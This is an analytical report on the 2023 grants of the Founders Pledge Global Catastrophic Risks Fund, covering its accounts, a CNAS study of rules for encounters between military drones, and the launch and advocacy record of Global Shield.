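# The first grants of the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, 2023

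## How the Fund began and what it paid out in 2023

The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund is a charitable fund that pays for work to prevent disasters on the scale of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on giving, opened the Fund in October 2022 and made the Fund's first grants in 2023. Those grants totaled only $322,170. The Fund's staff also found and vetted projects for outside donors, who gave those projects another $5.51 million by Founders Pledge's count. The money supported a new advocacy group, a study of how states might handle encounters between military drones, talks between American and Chinese nuclear experts, and a new body working on safeguards for made-to-order DNA.

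Founders Pledge started in 2015. Its members, mostly founders of technology companies, promise to give away part of what they earn when they sell their stakes. The staff research charities, advise members on where to give and handle the transfers. Founders Pledge's *2022 Impact Report* reports 1,767 members in 39 countries and $839 million in member donations since 2015, including $66 million for charities and funds that the staff recommend.

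### The launch

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, became the Fund's manager. Ruhl had come from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs think tank, and the Fund's first plans focused heavily on international security. On 26 October 2022, Ruhl published *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (Ruhl, 2022), which promised work on war between great powers, nuclear war, artificial intelligence (AI), biological catastrophes and any threats new technologies might bring. These are all global catastrophic risks, meaning threats that could kill hundreds of millions of people or more.

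Many funders already worked on some of those dangers. Ruhl differed from them by focusing on relations between the great powers, which Ruhl thought influenced several of the dangers at once. For instance, a clash between the United States and China over Taiwan could turn nuclear, and governments that distrust each other will struggle to agree on limits for military AI. Ruhl called this focus a current specialty and expected the Fund to broaden as it grew.

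Founders Pledge also planned to practise "active grantmaking", in which the funder helps an organisation shape a project instead of waiting for a finished proposal. It would provide seed money for new organisations, commit to some projects for several years, and fill gaps too small or awkward for traditional foundations. It particularly emphasised co-funding, because some projects cost more than one donor can pay and some recipients want several donors, either for security or because a varied list of supporters is a useful signal.

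One project, an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, already had a name when the Fund launched. The agreement would set rules for encounters between autonomous military vehicles. It would be a confidence-building measure, meaning an agreed practice, such as a signal, a notification or a rule of the road, that lowers the risk of states misreading each other. In 2023 the Fund paid the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, to study such an agreement.

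The same example was meant to appeal to two kinds of donor. Longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future, so they worry most about existential risks, which could extinguish humanity or permanently curtail its potential. Other donors mainly want to protect people alive now. Rules for autonomous weapons might reduce a near-term military danger and also give later efforts to govern far more powerful AI something to build on. In *What's the best elevator pitch for convincing people to give more*, from a public question-and-answer session in September 2023, Ruhl quoted the Fund's prospectus as saying that the two outlooks often converge "both on problems and on solutions". This claim helps with fundraising, but it is also plausible for the sort of project the Fund had in mind, since both groups want to prevent war between nuclear powers.

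Donors who thought the worst dangers lay further off could give to Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund. Launched in 2021, it invests nearly all its money for use decades from now, while the new Fund would give on a rolling basis. Founders Pledge explained the choice in December 2022 with imaginary donors. "Alex", who expects powerful AI soon and thinks present-day safety work will help, puts 80% into the new Fund and 20% into the patient one. "Bo" expects future AI to look nothing like today's and reverses the split.

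### How the managers choose grants

The Fund's page on the donation platform Every.org, titled *Founders Pledge*, lists what the managers consider when they weigh a grant. The first is counterfactual impact, the difference the money makes compared with what would have happened without it. Even a good project rates poorly on this measure if another foundation was about to pay for it, so the managers also look for funding gaps. They consider whether the organisation is strong and whether they can work with partners they trust. They look for policy windows, short periods in which officials are open to a change. They also try to avoid harm, including from "information hazards", true information that would help someone do damage if it spread. This concern is most obvious in biology, where research on weak points can also show people how to exploit them.

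The managers publish no scores or weights for these criteria. They review grants every quarter and move faster when something is urgent. They generally don't take applications, so a project's chances depend a good deal on whether the managers notice it. Founders Pledge pays the running costs from other donations, so all contributions to the Fund go to grants.

Much of this is hits-based giving: backing projects that will probably fail but would do a great deal of good if they succeeded. In a late-2023 appeal on the site of Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give and recommends where, Ruhl wrote that the Fund favoured such bets, "often via policy advocacy". (Giving What We Can's *Election Candidate*, as the appeal was titled, raised $60 against a goal of $50.)

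A participant in the September 2023 session pressed Ruhl on how hard it is to evaluate policy advocacy. Research must raise awareness or money for advocacy, the advocacy must persuade officials, and the officials must act differently before the risk falls. Every step can fail, and the participant doubted that anyone could justify the spending except from prior beliefs about what works. Ruhl agreed that this was "definitely difficult". Ruhl thought it was best to compare grants with one another using "impact multipliers", features that should make one grant do more good than another, instead of trying to measure the absolute good each one does.

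In 2021, Founders Pledge's Global Health and Development Fund gave $11,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which used the money to buy 7,747 mosquito nets. Founders Pledge expected the nets to prevent ten deaths. The 2023 catastrophic-risk grants came with no similar estimate, and it is hard to see how one could be made.

### Three kinds of money

Founders Pledge's announcements often run together money from different pockets, so it helps to separate them at the start.

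A Fund grant comes from the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. Members and the public pay into the Fund, and its managers decide where the money goes. A member grant comes from a Founders Pledge member, often through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose owner recommends grants over time. Members sometimes give to the same recipient alongside the Fund. In an advised grant, the Fund's managers found and evaluated the grant, but an outside donor paid for it. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists advised grants under their own heading and specifies that the money moved through the donors' own channels, separately from the Fund.

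The managers controlled the first kind of money and only influenced the others. Outsiders can rarely tell how much influence they had, since a wealthy donor who takes advice might have found the same project unaided or might never have heard of it. Donors also don't always follow advice. In 2022, Founders Pledge's advisers worked with 136 members, who followed 60% of the recommendations.

### The 2023 accounts

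According to *Global catastrophic risks*, Founders Pledge's review of 2023, members and the public contributed $534,688 in the Fund's first full year, the Fund granted $322,170, and outside donors paid out $5,510,000 in advised grants.

The Fund spent about 60% of what it took in during 2023 and kept roughly $212,500 for later. For every dollar it granted, its managers reported advising on about $17 of other people's money. One advised grant, the $3 million that helped launch the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), was more than five times everything the Fund collected that year. The launch plan included pooling donations to fund projects too big for individual donors, but in the first year the pool paid for the small projects and individual philanthropists paid for the big ones.

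The table lists the 2023 grants that Founders Pledge describes in connection with the Fund, one related member grant, and one advised grant from January 2024 that probably counts towards the 2023 total.

| Date | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Global Shield, to launch an advocacy organisation | Part of $550,000 given jointly with six members | Fund grant and member grants |
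| 2023 | CNAS, for a one-year project on an autonomous incidents agreement | No separate figure in the 2023 accounts | Fund grant |
| September 2023 | Pacific Forum, for US-China nuclear dialogues | $200,000 | Advised grant |
| October 2023 | IBBIS, seed funding | $3,000,000 | Advised grant |
| By October 2023 | Carnegie-Tsinghua Center, for US-China dialogues in Beijing | $160,000 | Member grants |
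| January 2024 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to launch "Averting Armageddon" | $2,504,000 | Advised grant |

Two of these recipients, Pacific Forum and the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center, run Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts and former officials of rival states. Talks that also include serving officials are called Track 1.5.

The table is least certain about the Fund's own money. Founders Pledge names Global Shield and CNAS as recipients but does not divide the $322,170 between them in the accounts, or say whether they received all of it. The $550,000 figure for Global Shield comes from a later Founders Pledge review, *Reducing global risks*, which covers 2024 and combines the Fund's share with that of six members. That is more than the Fund paid out in all of 2023, so at least $227,830 of it must have come from the members or from Fund money paid in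 another year.

INHR, an organisation that runs talks on AI between American and Chinese experts, may be missing from the table. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* page lists it among the Fund's past recipients without giving a year. The INHR entry in Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* confirms that some of the money came from the Fund. The only dated activity in that entry is a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI, where INHR briefed policymakers on how AI could worsen biological risks. The 2023 accounts do not mention INHR. The evidence suggests that the Fund first paid INHR in 2024, though 2023 is possible because Founders Pledge itemises so little of the $322,170.

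American tax records show that the Fund's grants were a small part of Founders Pledge's business. Intellispect's *Founders Pledge Inc*, a summary of the US organisation's filings, reports $33,029,496 in grants to 76 organisations for 2023. These included $1,846,000 for the team at the Alignment Research Center that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and $1,586,000 for the ALLFED Institute, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Each was at least about five times the Fund's total, so the Fund cannot have been the main source of either. Across all its channels, the Founders Pledge community gave $30.3 million in 2023 to charities working on global risks, and the Fund's grants equalled about 1% of that.

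Ruhl's 2023 pay was $122,390, equal to 38% of what the Fund granted, according to ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc* page, which draws on the same filings. Ruhl also spent much of the year writing research reports, and Founders Pledge did not take the salary out of contributions. Still, the Fund would look expensive to run if judged on its own grants alone, and the case for that expense in 2023 rests largely on the advised grants.

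### Figures that do not agree

The three advised grants that Founders Pledge still lists add up to $5,704,000, which is $194,000 more than the advised total of $5,510,000 in the 2023 accounts. Only two of them, the IBBIS and Pacific Forum grants, are dated 2023, and together they are worth $3.2 million. The Carnegie grant must account for most of the remainder, presumably because the donor committed the money in 2023 and paid it the following January. The IBBIS and Carnegie grants alone come to $5,504,000, within $6,000 of the reported figure, which suggests that someone left Pacific Forum's $200,000 out of the total. This is a guess, since Founders Pledge describes the Pacific Forum grant as advised in the same accounts. Counting only the grants dated 2023 gives $3.2 million and lowers the ratio of advised money to Fund grants from 17 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

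The published figures differ more for 2024. In its review of that year, Founders Pledge reported $5.1 million contributed to the Fund and $2.1 million granted to 12 organisations and projects. Its *2025 Impact Report* on the Fund gives all-time totals of $10,926,221 contributed and $3,573,260 granted, including $8,252,884 contributed and $1,676,315 granted in 2025. Subtracting the 2025 amounts leaves about $2.67 million contributed and $1.90 million granted from the launch to the end of 2024. Subtracting the 2023 amounts as well leaves no more than about $2.1 million contributed and $1.6 million granted in 2024.

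Founders Pledge warns that exchange rates and planned spending make its balances differ slightly from money in minus money out. That accounts for a difference of about $110,000 in the 2025 report, but the disagreement over contributions is more than twenty times as large. More likely, the 2024 review counted money from outside the Fund. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* does so for 2025, giving $10.8 million for the whole programme, including the Patient Philanthropy Fund and members' direct gifts. But it also reports 277% growth in giving over the year before, which would put the whole programme at about $2.9 million in 2024, so the lower figures look more trustworthy. None of this affects the $322,170 for 2023, which no later report contradicts.

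The Fund soon outgrew its first year on any of these counts. In 2025 it granted $1.68 million to ten projects, about five times the 2023 sum, and took in about fifteen times as much as in 2023. Most of the money it took in that year was still unspent in December, when its balance was $7.46 million. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* grant list records a June 2026 grant of $400,000 to the AI safety organisation FAR.AI for a single project, more than all the Fund's 2023 grants combined. According to Coefficient Giving's *Christian Ruhl* profile, Ruhl, the Fund's first manager, joined that grantmaker in June 2025, although Founders Pledge credits Ruhl as a co-lead of the Fund into 2026.

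### Giving What We Can withdraws its recommendation

Giving What We Can used to recommend the Fund to its donors but has since stopped. It relies on specialist evaluators rather than evaluating charities itself, and it originally included the Fund because Founders Pledge, which it regarded as an evaluator focused on impact, managed it. It then adopted a stricter rule, under which it would recommend only what an evaluator endorsed, and only if its own researchers had investigated that evaluator and chosen to rely on it. The Fund did not qualify. Donors can still give to it through Giving What We Can's platform, which has a lower standard and accepts work on an important problem if the approach looks reasonably promising based on public information.

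The decision included no finding about any particular grant, and it probably came too early to be a response to results. An older version of Giving What We Can's page, *Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, shows the notice of removal beside a line on how the Fund "will" allocate donations, starting in 2023. It is also unclear from the notice whether the researchers examined Founders Pledge and decided against relying on it, or had not examined it. Either way, donors who give to the Fund through that platform are relying on Founders Pledge's own judgement of its grants.

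## The grant for rules on encounters between military drones

Founders Pledge granted $100,000 to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2023, according to US tax filings. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, a summary of those filings, gives the purpose as a one-year project on understanding an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. If all the money came from the Fund, as Founders Pledge's accounts imply, the grant was 31% of the Fund's spending that year, and the remaining $222,170 went to Global Shield and any other recipients.

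Ruhl had proposed such an agreement when the Fund launched, for near-term and long-term reasons. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* advised donors to fund confidence-building measures rather than the main alternative, a treaty banning autonomous weapons. It recommended starting with the few states most likely to build and use the weapons, even if that left most countries out. This makes sense if the main worry is war between nuclear powers. Unlike a ban, a rule about how drones behave near each other lets those powers keep the weapons they are investing in.

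CNAS had already published a report on confidence-building measures for military AI, *AI and International Stability* (2021), in which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre pointed to a Cold War naval agreement as a precedent. CNAS was also well funded, so it might have found money for the study elsewhere. The foundation Good Ventures gave it $1,533,869 for AI policy in 2023, according to Grantable.

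### The Cold War model

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972, after years of their ships and aircraft harassing each other at close range and sometimes colliding. Both sides promised to follow the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions, signal their intentions and stop staging mock attacks. Their officers met every year to review incidents. The agreement didn't limit how many ships or weapons either side could have, which made it much easier to accept than a disarmament treaty. Collisions and near-collisions became rarer and less severe, though Soviet warships were still shouldering American ones aside in the 1980s.

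The agreement has a gap concerning drones. On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter jet dumped fuel and flew in front of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, then struck it. The drone crashed in international waters. Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, wrote in *Uncrewed but Confident* (War on the Rocks, May 2024) that the Russian pilot's actions would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

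Agreements between the United States and China have similar gaps. Their 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air appears to exclude uncrewed warships. It tells commanders not to shine lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but gives no guidance on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming the link to its operator. A 2015 supplement on encounters between aircraft is ambiguous when one is uncrewed. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which navies around the western Pacific use, also leaves out uncrewed warships and provides no way to communicate with them.

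The older law of the sea fits drones no better. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* cites as examples the duties to keep a look-out and to help people in distress, both of which presuppose somebody aboard.

### What Shugart studied

Shugart, an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, set out the full case in March 2024 in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability*. The Fund's grant very probably paid for this report, since the subject and timing match, although CNAS (2024) announced it without mentioning Founders Pledge. In a note to Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response*, the staff mention the earlier funding for the incidents agreement and add that they advised Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that channels donations to charities, to fund a workshop and scenario exercise. Shugart's study included such an exercise, which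 further supports the connection. The Effektiv Spenden money would count as an advised grant, and it suggests that the $100,000 did not cover the whole cost.

Shugart focused on the United States and China, and on aircraft and vessels. He conceded that few major wars have started by accident, but gave several reasons why these two countries might be at greater risk. They would probably disagree about whose waters or airspace an incident happened in. Their armed forces seldom used the communication links that could help defuse an incident. Most important, the side that first attacks effectively in naval missile warfare has a large advantage, so a commander who mistakenly believes an attack has begun has a strong reason to fire.

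Shugart drew on the history of confidence-building measures and interviews with experts, then tested draft rules in a tabletop exercise, a game in which participants talk through a crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution at Stanford, helped design the exercise. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, which is set six years ahead in the South China Sea. The United States sends an aircraft carrier and its escorts to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions, and both superpowers deploy large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, ships and submarines.

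The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then ignored them. Shugart told Breaking Defense that Washington "likely isn't giving away much", because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. That is a good argument that the United States would lose little by adopting the rules, but if American drones would follow them regardless, a declaration changes little about how they move. It can still make them more predictable to Chinese commanders and put some diplomatic pressure on Beijing.

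The exercise also produced a less encouraging result. Shugart wrote in War on the Rocks that scenario exercises indicated the measures might be ineffective in a full-blown crisis. The two findings are compatible, since rules could prevent accidents in ordinary times and still fail under pressure. But the players were in the middle of a crisis, so the exercise was a better test of how the rules would work in a crisis than in ordinary times. And although experts convened by two American institutions can find weaknesses in a draft, they can't show how Chinese officers would respond to it.

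Shugart also argued that efforts to ban lethal autonomous weapons in the air and at sea would probably fail. Israel's Harpy and the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile already pick out targets with their own sensors. Autonomy is mostly software, so a remotely piloted craft and an autonomous one can look the same. In a war, each side would try to cut the other's communications, so both have a reason to build weapons that work without an operator.

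Those are serious arguments, but CNAS was hardly a neutral place to weigh a ban. Its list of donors from October 2023 to September 2024 includes the drone makers Northrop Grumman ($500,000 or more) and Anduril ($50,000 to $99,999), as well as Neal Blue, who gave through General Atomics, the maker of the MQ-9. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control of its work. Founders Pledge also favoured confidence-building measures over a ban, so nobody funding the project had much reason to argue for a ban.

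### What each side could check

American and Chinese officers have little reason to take each other's word, so Shugart thought the rules should cover things each side can see for itself. Observers on another ship or aircraft can tell where a drone is, how fast it is moving, what lights and markings it has and, sometimes, whether it is armed. They can also compare its broadcast position with their own sensor readings and, over time, judge whether it follows the agreed rules in routine encounters.

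Forces that encounter a military drone cannot readily tell whether a person or a program is steering it, how it will respond to an attack, or how many other drones are in the area. It can also be unclear who owns it, because several countries may buy the same model and private contractors operate some craft for governments. The company Saildrone, for instance, has run uncrewed vessels for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf.

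CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by its ability, once activated, to select and attack targets without further human intervention. Nobody on a passing ship can see whether a drone has that ability, which is a problem for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement. Shugart avoided the problem by writing rules for all uncrewed systems, whether or not a human controls them.

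That is sensible for preventing collisions, but it weakens the Fund's longer-term reason for the grant. Rules about radio frequencies and safe flying do little to help negotiators find out what an advanced AI system has learned to do. The talks might still give governments useful practice for harder negotiations later.

### The three steps

Shugart recommended that the United States start by announcing that it will apply the existing codes to its uncrewed craft. It could do this alone, though ideally countries such as Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea would make similar announcements at the same time. The United States would keep the right to suspend the policy at any time. Shugart acknowledged in War on the Rocks that China might find the announcement suspicious because the United States had made it first.

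Next, American and Chinese officials would use their existing maritime talks to make small amendments that extend the current agreements to uncrewed craft. Either side could suspend these amendments as well.

The last step is a fuller agreement. Both sides would provide working radio frequencies, where feasible, so that crewed and uncrewed craft can communicate. They would avoid blinding each other's navigation sensors or interfering with control links, and would fly their drones to minimise danger to other aircraft. They might also warn each other when operators lose control of a craft, and announce areas where drones would go unarmed during a crisis. Neither side would put nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines.

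The nuclear promise is the only one that neither government could suspend. But Shugart lists whether a drone carries a nuclear weapon among the things that outsiders cannot readily check. An expert interviewed for the study also pointed out that the Pentagon has a long-standing policy of not discussing whether particular ships, submarines or aircraft have nuclear weapons aboard. The promise could still be worth making, but both sides would have to take it largely on trust.

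### How much such rules can do

In the report CNAS published, Shugart was unusually frank about the weaknesses of its proposal. He wrote that successful confidence-building measures are rare and that negotiating them can use up trust. He also thought they probably would not have prevented the Black Sea collision, because a state that wants to break an agreement can do so. The collision is therefore good evidence of a gap in the rules, but not that closing it would have saved the drone. An agreement would at most have given Washington a clear breach to complain about.

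China and India show both the value and the limits of such agreements. The two countries had several agreements to reduce tension along their border, but their troops still fought a series of deadly clashes from 2020. The agreements may have kept the death toll down, since restrictions on weapons near the border led soldiers to fight with fists and clubs instead of guns. Some Indians now regard the agreements as nearly meaningless because both sides regularly violate them. An agreement could also make escalation more likely if one side treated a violation during a crisis as grounds for retaliation.

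The success of such rules depends heavily on whether China wants encounters to be safe. Shugart found some reason for optimism in Chinese military doctrine, which emphasises controlling crises and avoiding accidental war. But he also wrote in War on the Rocks that Chinese officials deliberately raise the perception of risk to discourage American operations near China. If so, a rule that makes those operations safer takes away some of Beijing's leverage. Chinese warships have made dangerously close approaches to American ships despite the existing memorandum. Beijing also tends to think trust must come before verification, while Western governments more often hope that verification will create trust.

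Drones can also make a crisis less dangerous. Destroying one kills nobody, so attacking a drone is a less risky way for a government to show resolve than attacking a crewed ship. Shugart called this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation and expected that governments might set the rules aside to use it. The right of suspension, which allows this, makes the agreement easier to sign, but it also lets governments drop the rules just when an accident would be most dangerous.

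The remaining, fairly modest case for the rules is that they could help prevent accidents in ordinary times, when both sides want to avoid them. Studying them was still a reasonable use of $100,000.

### What governments have done since

No government appears to have adopted the proposals. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (spring 2026), Horowitz still described an Autonomous Incidents Agreement as something states could create. It is too early to call the idea a failure, because Shugart had in mind measures that might take effect over roughly five to fifteen years. He told Breaking Defense that the work might at least "set aside some concrete proposals for a better time".

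Broader diplomacy on military AI has had mixed results. Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, but the United States launched it in 2023, before Shugart's report came out. At a 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of 20 non-binding principles, Dawn reported. The United States and China both declined, although the United States had endorsed a more modest document at an earlier summit. The principles included human responsibility for weapons and clear chains of command. Even if both countries had signed, the principles would not have covered what a drone operator should do near a foreign warship.

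In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Matt Lerner, who leads research at Founders Pledge, credits years of patient work for that commitment. But it does not cover encounters between drones, and it does not fill the gaps in the 2014 memorandum.

Civilian regulators have made more progress. In 2024, Shugart reported that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, planned to bring in voluntary guidance for autonomous ships in 2025 and a mandatory version in 2028. The IMO adopted a voluntary code in May 2026, effective 1 July (Friedman, *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, 2026). The resolution adopting the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* refers to commercial use, so it does not settle how warships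 should behave. Shugart expected military agreements to borrow from civilian rules, as the 1972 agreement did, so the code could still help.

### Later grants to CNAS

The Fund later made two more grants to CNAS, each for a different project. In 2024 it gave $156,774 according to the tax filings, or $156,770 according to Founders Pledge, for research on how the US government could detect and respond to dangerous AI systems. The plans included stronger protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and a possible safety review board. In 2025 it gave $250,000 for a Track 2 dialogue on AI governance among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which together make much of the equipment and many of the chips that advanced AI needs.

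With the 2023 grant, that comes to $506,774. The repeat grants suggest that the Fund's managers were happy with CNAS, but neither paid for a campaign to get Shugart's rules adopted. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* still lists confidence-building measures for military AI among the work it funds.

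## The grant that helped launch Global Shield

Global Shield is an advocacy organisation in Washington, DC, that asks governments to prepare for all global catastrophes together instead of one threat at a time. It calls this an all-hazards approach. In its profile on the jobs site Idealist (*Global Shield*), it describes itself as the first international advocacy organisation devoted to reducing global catastrophic risk. Founders Pledge doesn't name the founders in its accounts of the grant, but it wrote that the money filled "an urgent funding gap" and let the existing team continue its work and launch the organisation.

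Six Founders Pledge members and the Fund together gave $550,000. Founders Pledge hasn't published the Fund's share or the exact date of its grant. If the Fund paid its whole share in 2023, that share was at most the $222,170 left after the CNAS grant, or 40% of the total. The Fund may have paid more in a later year, since Founders Pledge mentions plural "targeted grants" to Global Shield. Founders Pledge counted the launch among the Fund's achievements for 2023, so at least some of the Fund's money probably arrived that year.

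### Why fund a group that works on everything?

Founders Pledge argued that Global Shield filled a "critical gap in global policy" by promoting "threat-agnostic" policies, which help whichever disaster comes. Nobody knows which catastrophe will come first, but some preparations are useful in most of them. For example, a plan for feeding people after months without electricity would work in much the same way after a nuclear strike, a solar storm or a cyberattack. The grant's size and timing also counted in its favour. If a promising team was about to run out of money, $550,000 could determine whether the organisation existed.

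The main objection is that preventing a catastrophe usually takes measures specific to the threat. Food stocks don't stop anyone from ordering dangerous DNA, and better emergency plans won't keep an AI company in control of its models. If two or three threats account for most of the danger, a group that covers everything may spend too little time on them. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) couldn't decide whether donors should back work on single risks or on the general category, though it felt it understood the effects of giving to single risks somewhat better.

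Global Shield was also less novel than Founders Pledge implied. GiveWell had found a few small organisations already working on catastrophic risk in general, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. One think tank, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), had hired a former Congressional Research Service analyst to help with outreach to the US government, according to GCRI's *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe*. Global Shield may well have filled a real but fairly narrow gap as the first group to do only advocacy on the subject, and to do it in several countries.

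### The law that came first

Most of Global Shield's reported results in the United States concern the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on 23 December 2022, before the Fund had made any grants.

In June 2022, Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, sponsored the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). According to the Congressional Budget Office's summary, the bill would have set up an interagency committee to assess the risks. The President would then have written a strategy based on the committee's advice, and the Department of Homeland Security would have run an exercise to test it. Outside groups were already lobbying for the bill. The Federation of American Scientists supported it in *Global Risk*, and two former members of Congress, Carson and Rogers (2022), urged Congress to pass it as soon as possible.

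The final version made the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for assessing the risks. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It counts only human extinction as an existential risk. The Secretary and the FEMA head must consult officials from across the government, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, NASA and the Treasury.

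The Secretary then has to report to four congressional committees. The first report was due within a year of the Act, and another is due every ten years after that. Each report must include:

- experts' estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately
- estimates for the most worrying individual threats, where these are feasible and credible
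- a list of possible threats that includes very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and why
- an account of what limits the department's ability to judge the risk, and how to overcome those limits

The Act also requires the department to add an annex to each of the federal government's interagency operational plans, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe. The strategy has to cover what happens if several levels of critical infrastructure are destroyed or offline for a long time. Global Shield promotes this kind of threat-agnostic policy, but Congress adopted this one without its help. Some of the group's future staff may have worked on the bill in earlier jobs, but the Fund's grant didn't pay for any such work.

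### The summit and the RAND assessment

In September 2024, Global Shield held a policy summit where members of Congress met people from FEMA, the research institute RAND and other organisations to discuss how to carry out the Act. RAND published its assessment of catastrophic and existential risk at the end of October. According to Founders Pledge, the assessment emphasised how much more the government needs to do to understand and manage these risks, and became the basis for the Department of Homeland Security's report to Congress.

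In its review of 2024, Founders Pledge said only that RAND's assessment came out after the summit. Its 2025 fundraising appeal, *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, made the much stronger claim that Global Shield had "driven Congressional action, leading to RAND's assessment".

That is wrong, or at best very misleading. The congressional action that led to the assessment was the 2022 Act. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) begin the assessment by explaining that Congress had required it. According to RAND's summary, reposted in *Posts tagged catastrophic risk*, FEMA and the department's science directorate asked the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center to help meet the requirement. RAND runs that centre for the department under a separate 2002 law (RAND, 2024, annual report), so the department was turning to its usual researchers. Pielke (2024) also traces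 the assessment to the 2022 Act in *Global Existential Risks*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute.

Later lobbying also had little effect on the choice of subjects. RAND examined six threats and hazards, according to its *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). The Act itself gives six examples: pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies.

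The summit can't have led to the assessment, since RAND must have nearly finished it by September. The false claim may have come from careless editing rather than an attempt to mislead. The same appeal lists clean energy and the conversion of Chinese coal plants among the catastrophic-risk fund's focuses, which looks like text left over from a climate appeal. But donors who read the fund's appeal would still have gotten the wrong idea of what their money could do.

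Global Shield could more plausibly claim to have helped keep attention on the Act. The department's report was due in December 2023, and RAND's assessment appeared ten months later. Officials can easily neglect a reporting requirement once its sponsors have moved on, and Portman left the Senate soon after the Act passed. Bringing members of Congress and FEMA officials together to discuss the Act makes such neglect less likely. Global Shield could also press for the emergency plans, which may matter more than the report. It is unclear how much difference the summit made, because Founders Pledge doesn't identify anything officials did differently afterwards.

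### The review of continuity plans

Continuity-of-operations plans set out how government offices will keep working during a disaster, for instance by moving to other sites or handing duties to other staff. According to Founders Pledge, Global Shield worked with Congress to mandate a new review of whether the American plans are adequate. Founders Pledge considers them outdated.

This review is Global Shield's best claim to a result in Washington. The Act's provisions on the assessment and the report don't require one, so it probably came from a later measure, when Global Shield was already active. But the idea was older, since Carson and Rogers had praised the bill in August 2022 for pairing the risk assessment with reviews of continuity plans. Global Shield may have revived a proposal that Congress had dropped.

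Founders Pledge doesn't name the law that mandated the review or the agency responsible for it, so the claim is hard to check. Mandating a review is also only a first step, because someone has to carry it out and the agencies then have to fix any problems it reveals.

Even with the law in hand, it would be hard to say how much credit Global Shield deserves. A bill needs sponsors, committee staff and votes, and several groups often push for it. Each group can truthfully say that it asked for the measure and that Congress then passed it. If every group's donors count the whole measure as their own result, it will be counted several times. Better evidence would include a draft by Global Shield that matches the final text, or a statement from congressional staff that the provision would have failed without the group. Founders Pledge offers neither in its reviews.

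### Australia and NATO

Global Shield has a fuller public record in Australia. Between August 2025 and May 2026, its Australian branch made at least five submissions to the Department of Home Affairs. The earliest, Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on Horizon 2* (2025), dealt with cyber security strategy. The others concerned the law and rules that protect critical infrastructure. The branch also sits on the department's Resilience Expert Advisory Group.

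The most detailed of these papers is Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on Proposed Amendments* (2026). Australian law lets a minister order infrastructure companies to deal with a security risk, but only after the domestic intelligence agency has issued a formal adverse assessment. The department proposed replacing this assessment with tailored advice from the agency, which would let the minister act faster.

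Global Shield Australia supported the change. The power covers only threats such as espionage, sabotage and foreign interference, not unintended failures, including those caused by space weather or by faulty software, as in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. Global Shield Australia wanted it to also cover serious threats to the country's social or economic stability, as the government's stronger emergency powers already do. It also asked for published guidance and regular exercises, so that a crisis wouldn't be the first time companies saw the power used.

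The department had also proposed a power to restrict risky suppliers and products, which it discussed mainly in terms of foreign ownership. Global Shield Australia pointed out that an AI system can be dangerous wherever it comes from, for example because its developer tested it poorly or because users can easily get around its safeguards. This is a good answer to the worry that working on many hazards dilutes attention, because the group's broad remit gave it a reason to join a technical consultation on infrastructure, where it raised a specific risk from AI.

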